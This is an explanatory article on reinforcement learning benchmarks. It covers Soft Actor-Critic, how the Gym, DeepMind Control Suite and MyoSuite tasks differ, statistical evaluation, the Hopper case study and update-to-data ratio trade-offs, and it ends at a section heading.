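# Sample efficiency and computational efficiency in reinforcement learning benchmarks: why the best results on one task suite may not carry over to another

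## What the benchmarks measure and how the algorithms learn

Sample efficiency measures how much practice a reinforcement learning algorithm needs to learn a task, and computational efficiency measures how much computing it needs. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Much of the research uses simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah or a human hand. Researchers collect these tasks into suites and rank competing algorithms on both measures, but the rankings on one suite do not always carry over to another. Several algorithms that led on the best-known suite, the locomotion tasks of OpenAI Gym, became unstable or failed on the DeepMind Control Suite and on MyoSuite.

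### Agent, environment and critic

In every task, an agent (the learning program) acts in an environment (the simulated body and its surroundings). The agent receives an observation, typically a list of joint angles and velocities, and picks an action, a list of numbers that sets the effort of each motor. The simulator then advances time by a fraction of a second and returns the next observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Each exchange is called an environment step. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting pose until the body falls or a time limit is reached, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

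The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that turns an observation into a probability distribution over actions. The agent learns by adjusting this network to increase the return. An action's consequences can arrive late. For example, a lunge may earn reward now and cause a fall forty steps later. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return of a given action in a given state. The estimate usually discounts future rewards, so that a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly less than 1.

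Algorithms differ in what they do with old experience. An on-policy method such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs new data for nearly every policy update and then discards it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, identified this as one reason reinforcement learning needs so much data. Their algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), is off-policy, so it stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and learns from each one many times. SAC is still one of the most widely used algorithms in the field, and Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain why this reuse is valid. A stored transition records how the simulator responded to an action in a given state, and that response doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. The current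 policy enters the calculation only at the next state, where SAC samples a new action from it.

### One update of Soft Actor-Critic

SAC is called "soft" because it maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy. The bonus keeps the agent exploring. A number α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus, and the 2018 version of the algorithm tunes α automatically during training.

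SAC alternates between acting and learning. It takes a step in the simulator, puts the transition in the buffer, and then makes a gradient update, a small change to the networks' weights that reduces an error. The update begins with a random batch of stored transitions. For each of them SAC computes a target, which is an improved guess at what the critic should have put out, and then moves the critic toward it. The critic's loss is the average squared gap between the two:

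$$L(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-\big[\,r+\gamma\big(\min_{j=1,2}Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here *s*, *a*, *r* and *s′* are the state, action, reward and next state of a stored transition, and 𝔼 is the average over the batch. *Q* with weights θᵢ is the critic being trained, and *i* is 1 or 2 because SAC has two critics. Everything inside the square brackets is the target, which is the reward *r* the agent received plus γ times an estimate of everything that comes later. For that estimate, SAC draws a new action *a′* from the current policy π at *s′* and computes its value. The term −α log π(*a′*|*s′*) is the entropy bonus, which grows as *a′* becomes less probable under the policy. If the task really ended at *s′*, say because the robot fell, the target is just *r*.

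For example, if the reward is 0.8, γ is 0.99, the two later values are 50 and 52, and the entropy bonus is 0.3, then the target is 0.8 + 0.99 × (50 + 0.3), or about 50.6. A critic that valued the action at 48 is 2.6 too low, so the update raises its estimate a little.

The bar over θ in the target marks a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. Without it, every change to the critic's weights would also shift the target the critic is trained to match. After each update, SAC moves the copy's weights a small fraction τ of the way toward the critic's, θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄ (half a percent of the distance when τ = 0.005). SAC also takes the minimum over two independently trained critics, which reduces the bias that arises because a policy trained to favor high estimates also favors those that are too high by accident. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even a 21-dimensional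 humanoid task with one critic, but that two sped up training significantly, most of all on the harder tasks.

After updating the critic, SAC updates the policy. For each state in the batch, it draws an action from the policy and changes the policy's weights to reduce α log π(*a*|*s*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*). This shifts probability toward actions to which the critic assigns high values, while keeping some randomness. The reward affects this step only through the critic's estimates, so errors in the critic carry over to the policy. That dependence matters for CrossQ and Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the two descendants of SAC whose results vary most from suite to suite. CrossQ removes the target network and adds a normalization layer to the critic. MBPO trains SAC mostly on transitions generated by a learned model of the environment.

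### Two efficiencies and one ratio

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps an algorithm needs to reach a given performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, writes it as 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score on a chosen task. Most papers instead fix the number of steps and compare scores. Dorner prefers to fix the score because needing half as many steps means twice the efficiency, whereas it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good. Both methods require choosing a threshold or a budget, and that choice affects the results. For control tasks with joint positions and velocities as input, the estimated time for the best sample efficiency to double ranged from 5 to 24 months, depending on the task and the score.

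Computational efficiency is how little computing or elapsed time an algorithm needs to reach a given performance on stated hardware. The definition includes the hardware because training time depends heavily on it. In 2015 DQN, the first deep network to play most of the standard Atari games, trained on 200 million frames per game in 9.5 days. Dorner records that in 2019 MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours, using tens of Google's specialised chips. MuZero used a hundred times the data in about a twentieth of the time, but much of that difference is due to the machines, so it is little evidence by itself about the algorithms.

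Researchers can measure both sample efficiency and computational efficiency from learning curves, which plot an agent's return against training steps or time. Suppose algorithm A reaches a return of 5,000 after 300,000 steps and six hours, and algorithm B reaches it after 600,000 steps and two hours on the same machine. At that threshold, A is twice as sample-efficient, but B is three times as computationally efficient. If the algorithms' curves cross, a different threshold can reverse their order.

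The update-to-data (UTD) ratio, which some papers call the replay ratio, is the setting that most directly links the two plots. It is the number of gradient updates per environment step. SAC usually uses a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 20, a run of one million steps involves 20 million updates instead of one million, which takes much more computation and does not always increase how much the algorithm learns from each sample.

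Whether sample efficiency or computational efficiency matters more depends on where the data come from. A simulator can produce steps quickly and with little effort. On a real robot, each step takes real time, and falls cause damage. Haarnoja and colleagues taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours of real-world training. An algorithm that needed a hundred times as many steps would have taken more than a week of continuous training.

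### Three suites on one physics engine

OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a software toolkit with a common interface to many tasks. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the accompanying paper, lists the benchmark rllab among its forerunners. Duan, Chen and colleagues built rllab at Berkeley and OpenAI and described it in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016). It already included the familiar bodies Swimmer, Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, all with the goal of moving forward as fast as possible. Duan and colleagues penalised large motor efforts and falling over, and noticed that agents could get stuck standing still or diving slowly forward. The score in Gym is the raw return, which has no common maximum across tasks, so a return of 3,000 on one body is not comparable with 3,000 on another.

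The DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) followed in January 2018. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a domain, which is a physical model, from a task, which is something to do with that model. The walker domain, for example, has the tasks stand, walk and run. The domains range from a single pendulum to a humanoid with 56 joints, and include a fish, a ball in a cup and a manipulator arm. To check that a task was solvable, the team ran several learning agents on it and revised the design until at least one succeeded. They put tasks that no agent could solve into a separate set. In the benchmark tasks, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return always lies between 0 and 1,000. A cheetah that runs steadily at 5 metres per second, half the speed at which its reward reaches the maximum, scores about 500. The common scale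 makes it easy to average scores across the suite.

Meta AI and the University of Twente released MyoSuite in 2022. Its actions are signals to simulated muscles, which can only pull and often span several joints. *MyoSuite* (Caggiano, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes models of a finger, an elbow and a hand with 23 joints and nearly 40 muscles, along with nine families of tasks, including turning a key, twirling a pen and rotating two balls in the palm. There are 204 tasks if variations in difficulty, starting position and muscle condition (such as fatigue) are counted separately. Papers that compare algorithms use far fewer. *SimBa* (2024), which proposes a network design for reinforcement learning, follows earlier work in using ten tasks, which are labelled "easy" if the goal is fixed and "hard" if it is random. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the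 goal. According to the documentation of MyoSuite 3, the 2026 version, policies trained on earlier versions may need retraining because some environments now behave differently.

MuJoCo is a physics engine, the software that computes how bodies move and collide, and all three suites run on it. But "the MuJoCo benchmark" in a paper usually means only the Gym locomotion tasks. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on Gym's successor, uses the engine's name as the heading for its eleven robot environments. Kleuker and colleagues even use the phrase "MuJoCo control tasks" for tasks from Brax, a separate simulator with its own versions of Ant, Hopper and others. An algorithm "tested on MuJoCo" may therefore not have been tested on any task from DMC or MyoSuite.

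### Seeds, averages and intervals

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can end with very different scores because the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the batches drawn from the buffer are all random. A seed is the starting point of the random number generator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote rather than an evaluation. Researchers typically repeat training with three to ten seeds per task to see how much the results vary.

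Suppose five runs on one DMC task give final returns of 700, 720, 760, 800 and 820. The mean is 760. The standard deviation is about 51, and dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 23. A 95% confidence interval based on Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of runs, is roughly 697 to 823. (If one repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean.) If a second algorithm averages 800 over five runs with the same spread, the 95% confidence interval for its 40-point lead is about 40 ± 74. That interval includes zero, so these runs do not show which algorithm is better.

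Student's *t* relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a methods guide, recommends the bootstrap as the default. This means repeatedly drawing new sets of runs at random from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the average each time to see how much it varies.

When scores are averaged over a whole suite, one extreme task can dominate the mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the interquartile mean (IQM) as a remedy. They rescale the scores to a common range, pool all runs from all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Say two tasks with four runs each give 0.02, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. The ordinary mean is 0.58 because one failed run pulls it down. The IQM uses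 only the four middle scores and comes to 0.65. If the run at 0.60 had failed as well, the mean would fall to 0.51 and the IQM would stay at 0.65. The IQM can therefore hide failures in up to a quarter of the runs.

Agarwal and colleagues then computed confidence intervals for published results on six DMC tasks. Papers had claimed that most of the algorithms beat at least one of the others, but the algorithms' intervals overlapped heavily. Most did not consistently rank above the methods they were supposed to improve on, so many of the reported gains were probably due to chance.

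More runs make an algorithm's score more precise on the tasks tested, but they don't show how well it will do on other tasks. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compares TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model before every action, with SAC, using SAC scores from an earlier paper. On DMC, TD-MPC2 averages a return of 820 ± 55 and SAC averages 631 ± 108. On MyoSuite, their success rates are 40% and 38%, each ± 20 percentage points. TD-MPC2 takes more than ten times as long as SAC to choose an action on both suites, but it clearly outperforms SAC only on DMC. Results can also differ between tasks with the same name. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares versions of Hopper from different suites and finds that the choice of version can drastically change how well the algorithms appear to perform.

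## How the three task suites differ

Gym, DMC and MyoSuite all run on MuJoCo, but they differ in how tasks are scored, when episodes end and what the agent controls. These differences affect how easily an algorithm learns, even when two suites contain a body with the same name. Much of the evidence comes from Hopper, a one-legged robot that appears in both Gym and DMC.

| Property | Gym locomotion | DMC | MyoSuite |
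|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score | Raw return, no common maximum | Return from 0 to 1,000 | Success rate |
| Early termination | Yes for bodies that can fall, such as Hopper; no for Half-Cheetah and Swimmer | No | Depends on the task |
| Start of an episode | Hopper: almost upright | Hopper: random rotation and joint angles | Fixed or random, depending on the variant |
| Actuators | Motors that turn a joint either way | Motors that turn a joint either way | Muscles that only pull |
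| Joint damping and armature | Hopper: higher than in DMC; Walker: same | Hopper: lower than in Gym; Walker: same | Vary with the anatomical model |
| Integration and timing | Runge–Kutta for Hopper, Walker and Humanoid; Hopper acts every 0.008 s | Semi-implicit Euler; Hopper acts every 0.02 s | Physics step of 0.002 s |
| Contact | Hopper: no touch sensors | Hopper: touch sensors at toe and heel | Fingers touch and move objects |

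### Reward scale

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the official specification of the Gym task, gives a reward with three terms. At each step the agent earns 1 point if the hopper is "healthy", plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared motor commands. Healthy means, in practice, that the torso is more than 0.7 metres high and leans by less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The speed term has no upper limit, but the penalty for motor commands never exceeds 0.003 per step. A hopper that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, and one that hops at 2 metres per second earns about 3,000.

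In DMC's hop task, the reward is the product of two scores. One is 1 when the torso is at least 0.6 metres above the foot and 0 otherwise. The other rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 2 metres per second, where it levels off. An agent that has learned only to balance therefore scores zero in DMC, whereas in Gym it already gets a third of a good hopper's return.

Reward scale also affects the critic. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no state in DMC can have a value above 100, leaving aside SAC's entropy bonus. A Gym hopper that receives 3 per step has values near 300, and faster bodies have higher ones. The critic network therefore has to produce outputs of very different sizes across the two suites, usually with the same learning rate. The balance between reward and entropy also changes. If SAC starts with the temperature α at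 1, a uniformly random action on DMC Hopper's four motors receives an entropy bonus of 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8, nearly three times the largest reward the task can give per step. SAC then adjusts α, but an algorithm with a fixed exploration bonus would need a different value for each suite.

In MyoSuite, the agent learns from a reward that measures partial progress, but the reported success rate depends on the threshold the designers chose. The easy version of the key-turning task requires half a rotation, so a policy that turns the key 170 degrees every time scores 0% and one that always reaches 180 degrees scores 100%. When Caggiano and colleagues disabled individual thumb muscles to see which the task needed, they counted successes at both 126 and 160 degrees, because a weakened thumb might reach 126 degrees but not 160.

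### What happens after a fall

In Gym Hopper, the episode ends as soon as the hopper is unhealthy. The next one starts with the torso at standing height and every position and velocity within 0.005 of a fixed value. If an untrained policy keeps the hopper up for 20 steps per episode, the agent goes through 500 starts and 500 falls in 10,000 steps, and almost every step earns the health bonus. Because a fall cuts off all later reward, the critic soon assigns lower values to states near a fall than to upright ones, which pushes the policy toward balancing before it can hop.

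DMC Hopper has no early termination, and the same untrained policy learns much less from the same number of steps:

1. The episode starts with the joints at random angles and the body rotated by a random amount, anywhere in the full circle. (The documentation of ManiSkill, a robotics simulator with its own version of the task, describes this randomization.) Only about 6% of these starts are within the 11 degrees of upright that Gym allows.
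2. Random torques soon leave the hopper on the ground with its torso too low. The height score is then 0, so the whole reward is 0, however the hopper moves.
3. The episode continues anyway. If the hopper was upright and moving forward for 20 steps, the other 980 earn nothing.
4. The agent stores all of these transitions. After ten episodes, 200 of the 10,000 transitions in the replay buffer contain a reward, so a random batch of 256 has about five.
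5. For the rest of the batch, the target consists only of the critic's own estimate of the next state and the entropy bonus. The critic has little evidence that one action on the ground is better than another, so the policy update mostly keeps the actions random.
6. Random torques rarely lift the body, so the next episode goes much the same way.

Voelcker and colleagues describe DMC Hopper's reward as effectively sparser than Gym's. DMC's formula gives some reward for any forward speed once the hopper is standing, but an untrained agent rarely gets it standing and so rarely earns anything. This differs from the usual meaning of a sparse reward in reinforcement learning, which is one the agent earns only on reaching a goal.

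Early termination also gives the critic some targets that don't depend on its own estimates. When the agent falls in Gym, the target is just the reward it received. DMC episodes end only at the time limit, which is not a failure, so a correct implementation of SAC still adds the estimated value of the next state. Every target in DMC Hopper therefore includes one of the critic's estimates, and errors in those estimates can persist for longer.

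With early termination, the agent gets no practice at standing up. A Gym Hopper policy is trained only in nearly upright positions, whereas a good DMC policy must also recover from the ground, which is partly why the DMC task is harder.

Gym lets users turn off termination, but doing so does not reproduce the DMC task. The hopper still starts upright, and the speed term still applies after a fall, so sliding forward along the ground earns reward. A Gym task can also change between versions. According to the Farama Foundation, version 5 of Hopper fixed a bug that had given the health bonus even on unhealthy steps.

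### Joints, time and touch

The bodies themselves also differ. Two settings that affect every movement are damping, a resistance that grows with a joint's speed, and armature, extra rotational inertia that stands in for the spinning parts of a motor. For a single joint, the relation is roughly

$$(I + I_{\text{arm}})\,\ddot q = u - d\,\dot q + \text{other torques}$$

where *q* is the joint's angle, *I* its ordinary inertia, *I*ₐᵣₘ the armature, *u* the motor's torque and *d* the damping. The dots mark speed and acceleration. More armature makes the joint slower to start and stop. More damping lowers its top speed, which is *u*/*d* when no other torque acts. Random actions therefore move a heavily damped joint less, and its next position is closer to its current one.

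*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compares the Gym and DMC versions of the simulated robots. Gym's Hopper has higher damping and armature than DMC's, which makes it more stable, while DMC's moves more freely. Gym's Humanoid also has higher stiffness and damping, with armature that varies by joint, while DMC's has looser arms and legs, extra stiffness in the hips and torso, and the same armature everywhere. The two Walkers, however, have identical damping and armature. Since ALM, a model-based algorithm, learns Gym's Walker and fails on DMC's, differences in damping and armature cannot explain that failure. They may still matter for Hopper and Humanoid, but the comparison includes no experiments that change only those settings.

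DMC and Gym also compute motion differently. MuJoCo advances time in small steps and estimates how far everything has moved at each one. DMC uses the semi-implicit Euler method, which calculates the forces once per step, updates the speeds, and uses the new speeds to update the positions. For these three bodies, Gym uses the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which tracks the true motion more closely because it calculates the forces four times per step and combines the results. Gym also uses shorter steps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suggest that these differences could produce significant discrepancies even between bodies with identical specifications.

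An environment step covers different amounts of simulated time in different suites. Gym Hopper takes an action every 0.008 seconds and DMC Hopper every 0.02 seconds, so 1,000 steps last 8 seconds in Gym and 20 in DMC. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Those 100 steps are 0.8 seconds in Gym and 2 seconds in DMC, so with the same γ the DMC agent takes account of rewards further ahead in simulated time. The longer step also gives it fewer chances per second to correct its balance. Sample efficiency is measured in steps too, and a budget of 500,000 steps is about 67 minutes of simulated hopping in Gym and 2 hours 47 minutes in DMC.

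The range of allowed actions can also differ between tasks and suites. Gym's Hopper accepts motor commands between −1 and 1, but the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* specifies a range of −0.4 to 0.4 for Gym's Humanoid. DMC uses −1 to 1 for every task. If an algorithm explores by adding random noise directly to its commands, noise of a given size is 2.5 times as large relative to the range on Gym's Humanoid as on DMC's.

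In all of these simulations, contact changes the motion abruptly. When the hopper's foot is on the ground, a torque at the ankle pushes the whole body, but in the air the same torque mainly swings the foot. Gym Hopper's 11 observations are positions, angles and speeds, so the agent must infer contact from the height and pose. (Gym's Humanoid does include contact forces among its 348 observations.) DMC Hopper has touch sensors, so the policy observes contact directly. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, which documents another version of the task, lists these sensors for the toe and heel. But an algorithm that learns to predict the next observation must also predict the sensor values, which is harder than predicting a smoothly changing angle because they jump when the foot lands.

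### Muscles instead of motors

MyoSuite changes the link between the action and the movement. In Gym and DMC, the agent's command becomes a torque on a joint almost directly. In MyoSuite, the command is a signal to a muscle, and the muscle takes time to respond. Caggiano and colleagues describe the process with these equations:

$$\dot a=\frac{u-a}{\tau(u,a)},\qquad F=a\,f_a(l)\,f_v(\dot l)+f_p(l)$$

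*u* is the agent's signal and *a* is the muscle's activation, or how strongly it is contracting. The activation moves toward the signal at a rate set by the time constant τ, which depends on both *u* and *a*. The force *F* is the activation times two factors, one for the muscle's length *l* and one for how fast that length is changing. The last term is the passive force of a stretched muscle, which is present even when the activation is zero. How far the force turns the joint depends on the muscle's leverage.

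Suppose τ is 40 milliseconds and the agent switches a relaxed muscle fully on. After 20 milliseconds, the activation has risen only 39% of the way to its full level. If the agent picks a new action at that point, much of the previous action's effect is still to come. With a motor, the action determines the joint's acceleration, which changes its speed and then its position. With a muscle, the action must first change the activation, which is why Caggiano and colleagues call the system third-order. The current activations are part of the system's state, and without them the agent could not tell how its earlier signals would continue to affect the muscles.

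Because muscles only pull, every joint needs them on opposite sides. The model elbow has one joint and six muscles, three to bend it and three to straighten it. The finger has four joints and five muscles. Opposing muscles weaken random exploration. If six equally strong muscles receive independent random signals between 0 and 1, the bending and straightening forces partly cancel, and the typical net force (its standard deviation) is about 24% of the maximum. For a motor given a random command between −1 and 1, the typical torque is 58% of the maximum. The muscles' slow response smooths the movement further. In the hand, a muscle may cross several joints, so a signal meant for one joint can also disturb others.

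The hand tasks add contact with loose objects. In the pen-twirling task, the fingers must keep the pen from falling while repeatedly touching and releasing it. Caggiano and colleagues trained agents with Natural Policy Gradient, an on-policy algorithm, for up to 5 million steps on most tasks. Rotating two balls in the palm took more than 70 million steps, and only one of five seeds succeeded.

Some MyoSuite variants also change the body. One halves every muscle's maximum force to simulate age-related muscle loss, and another makes muscles weaker as they work. A third moves a tendon from the index finger to the thumb, as a surgeon might after an injury. A policy that could turn the key before the tendon was moved failed afterwards and needed extensive retraining. Fatigue is a particular problem for off-policy learning because a tired muscle responds differently than it did when the agent stored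 its earlier transitions. Those transitions are misleading unless the observation includes the fatigue. The ten tasks in most algorithm comparisons leave these changes out, so their results reflect muscle control and object handling but not adaptation to a changing body.

The muscle model is still simplified. *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026), which describes a competition built on MyoSuite, notes that the simulated tendons are infinitely stiff, so they cannot store energy as real ones do. Simpler muscles make the simulation faster. Caggiano and colleagues found speedups of at least 60-fold over OpenSim, an established biomechanics simulator, while the hand's muscle forces differed from OpenSim's by about 4% of the peak force. Newer models cover more than the hand. The competition uses an arm with 63 muscles and a torso with 210 actuators, and MyoSuite's documentation now lists a walking task for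 simulated legs.

Algorithms can rank quite differently on MyoSuite than on DMC. In the scores that Goh and colleagues collected, DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model, has an average return of 735 on DMC, about 100 above SAC's. On MyoSuite it succeeds in only 14% of attempts, 24 percentage points below SAC. The 95% intervals overlap on both suites, so this is weak evidence that the ranking reverses. It also does not show that MyoSuite's simulated muscles are the cause, because its tasks differ from DMC's in almost every other respect. Researchers could test the effect of muscles more cleanly by training the same algorithm on MyoSuite's muscle-driven finger and on the version with ordinary motors that Caggiano and colleagues supply.

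### The Hopper case study

Voelcker and colleagues tested how much the choice between Gym and DMC affects a comparison of algorithms. They began with the modest requirement that an algorithm that does well on one benchmark task should also do well on others with a similar objective. Hopper seemed an easy case, since both suites include a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The researchers trained each algorithm from scratch in both suites rather than moving a trained policy from one simulator to the other.

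Three of the algorithms that Voelcker and colleagues tested learn from the task's reward: SAC, its model-based descendant MBPO, and Aligned Latent Models (ALM). ALM compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, learns to predict how those numbers will change, and uses the predictions to train its policy. The original papers for all three reported results on Gym. Voelcker and colleagues ran them on Gym Hopper, Gym Hopper without early termination, and DMC Hopper, with 30 seeds each. They took the hyperparameters from the original papers or standard implementations and kept them the same on all three versions. Training lasted up to 500,000 steps, but MBPO had fewer, as in its original paper, because it makes many more updates per step.

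On Gym Hopper, SAC learned to hop, and MBPO and ALM did as well or better. On DMC Hopper, SAC's return was only on the order of 100 out of a possible 1,000, and MBPO and ALM had returns near zero. Moderate tuning did not help MBPO or ALM. Each algorithm was run with 30 seeds, so a few unlucky runs cannot plausibly explain the failures. DMC Hopper is hard for other algorithms too, and several recent ones reach at most about 500. But TD-MPC2 also learns a model and performs well, so the failures do not show that learned models are useless on this task.

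The change in ranking matters more than the drop in scores, since Gym and DMC scale returns differently. A researcher who tested only on Gym would conclude that a learned model helps or at least does no harm, while one who tested only on DMC would conclude that it ruins SAC's performance. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which classifiers largely kept their relative order when other researchers built a new test set.

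The second version of Gym Hopper tested whether early termination explains the difference between the suites. Without early termination, SAC and ALM achieved similar returns to before, but MBPO did poorly. Since ALM does well in Gym without early termination but fails on DMC, something else must contribute to its failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found similarly uneven results with other bodies. MBPO did fairly well on the walker in both suites, even though DMC never ends an episode early. ALM learned the walker only in Gym, and both algorithms learned the humanoid in Gym but failed on it in DMC. They conclude that no single difference explains all these results, and MBPO has further problems with the accuracy of its learned model.

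This experiment rules out termination as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out sparse reward. A fallen hopper in the modified Gym task can still earn reward by moving forward, and every episode still starts upright. In DMC, the hopper not only isn't reset after a fall but also starts in a random pose and earns zero reward on the ground. To separate these causes, researchers would need to add them to Gym Hopper one at a time, and also test the extra joint and the different damping.

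The fourth algorithm, DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), does not use the task's reward at all. It tries to discover a set of distinct skills that might later be useful. At the start of each episode the agent receives a skill number *z*, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess that number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)$$

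where *q*(*z*|*s*) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill in state *s*, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of guessing it by chance. With 20 equally likely skills, a perfectly recognisable state earns log 20, or about 3, and a state that gives no clue earns 0.

In the original work on Gym Hopper, DIAYN produced a variety of moving skills. When Voelcker and colleagues trained it on DMC Hopper with 20 skills, the hopper moved into a particular pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and held it for the rest of the episode in almost all of the eight skills they show. This satisfies DIAYN's objective well, because a distinctive pose is easy to recognise and holding it earns close to the maximum reward at every step. In Gym, lying on the ground in an odd position would end the episode and cut off all later reward, so the agent has to keep its torso nearly upright. That leaves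 few still poses to choose from, so movement becomes a more useful way to tell skills apart.

The DIAYN evidence is less rigorous than the comparison of returns because it consists of pictures from one run of the researchers' own implementation, with no matching run on Gym without termination. But the difference in behaviour is striking, and the reward formula gives a clear reason for it. This suggests that the skills in the original paper came partly from Gym's termination rule, which a reader of the algorithm's description would probably overlook.

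One can object that the two Hoppers are different tasks. DMC's version has an extra link in the torso and therefore a fourth motor, and the numbers of observations and actions differ. On this view, it is unsurprising that an algorithm succeeds on one and fails on the other, and the result is weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

Voelcker and colleagues accept that the tasks differ, but argue that the differences should not matter this much, given what benchmarks are for. An engineer building a controller for one robot can tune the algorithm on a simulator of that robot until it works. But a researcher who reports results on Hopper usually uses the task to represent a wider class of problems, so the result is valuable only if it is informative about that class. If adding a joint and changing the reward is enough to reverse the ranking of algorithms, Gym Hopper is poor evidence even about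 other one-legged robots.

The reply is convincing about how researchers use benchmarks, but it doesn't settle which tasks should count as similar. DMC Hopper requires the agent to get up from the ground and Gym Hopper does not, so their objectives arguably differ too. Labels like "legged robot" group tasks by appearance, and nobody has shown that tasks in the same group are difficult for the same reasons. Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no good way to decide which tasks are similar, and they propose grouping tasks by quantities measurable on any benchmark, such as how hard it is to find reward by exploration. They also want papers to explain how the chosen tasks influenced the algorithm's design. The DIAYN paper, for example, would have reported that the method needs early termination to produce skills that move the agent.

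## How algorithms trade computation for samples

In the Hopper experiment, MBPO used fewer environment steps than SAC because it made many more gradient updates per step. Most sample-efficient algorithms likewise use more computation to reduce interaction with the environment. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts dozens of methods by whether they increase the number of updates per step, the size or number of the networks, or the amount of data. These choices affect sample efficiency and computational efficiency differently.

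### Why extra updates help

At a UTD ratio of 1, SAC learns from one batch of 256 stored transitions per environment step. A single update extracts little from the data, partly because reward information moves backward slowly. The target for each transition includes only its reward and the estimated value of the next state. When a hopper first earns reward for a good landing, the critic raises the value of the action just before it. Only later updates raise the value of the action before that, and so on back to the push-off.

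The target network adds another delay. It moves half a percent of the way toward the critic with each update, so it needs about 138 updates to close half the gap. Those updates take about 138 environment steps at a UTD ratio of 1, but only about seven at a ratio of 20. With more updates per step, the agent therefore collects its next data with a policy that reflects more of its past experience.

MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per environment step and needs far fewer steps than SAC on the Gym tasks. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether an algorithm could do as well without MBPO's learned model. Giving SAC more updates per step was not enough. On Gym Ant, it improved slightly with 5 or 10 but did much worse with 20.

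### What goes wrong at high ratios

One problem is overestimation, which SAC's two critics reduce but do not eliminate. When they overestimate an action's value, later updates use that estimate in their targets, which spreads the error to earlier states. New data can correct the error, because the agent tries the overrated action and receives less reward than predicted. But at a ratio of 20, SAC makes 20 updates for every new transition, so errors can grow more between corrections.

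Chen and colleagues measured these errors by running the current policy and comparing the critic's estimates with the discounted returns that followed. They recorded the average error and how much the errors varied between actions and states. The variation matters because overrating only some actions misleads the policy, whereas overrating every action by 10 leaves their ranking unchanged. With SAC at a ratio of 20, the average error fluctuated during training and the variation was large. They also collected 5,000 random transitions before the first update because they had found that many updates on very little data could make SAC diverge completely.

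A second problem comes from the replay buffer. SAC draws transitions uniformly, so an early transition has more chances to be in a batch than a late one. In a run of *T* steps with one update per step and a batch size of 256, SAC draws the transition from step *t* about 256 × ln(*T*/*t*) times. Over a million steps, that is about 1,770 draws for the transition from step 1,000 and 177 for the one from step 500,000. With 20 updates per step, both numbers are 20 times as large. The early transitions also come from a nearly random policy, and at first they are all the agent has.

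Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how damaging this can be. They trained SAC on DMC's quadruped-run task. In one version, the agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. "Primacy bias" is their term for this tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning.

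The researchers next tested whether the agent's data or its networks caused the failure. They trained SAC with nine updates per step on the same task, and it failed. They then gave its stored data to a new agent with the same settings but freshly initialized networks, and the new agent's returns rose quickly toward the best possible level. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

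This result also fits a broader explanation called loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data during training. One known cause is that some units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so if training makes its input negative for every transition, no gradient passes through the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. Overfitting to early data may cause this damage, and so may the constantly shifting targets. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the new agent had both undamaged networks and a large, varied buffer from the start.

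### Ensembles and dropout

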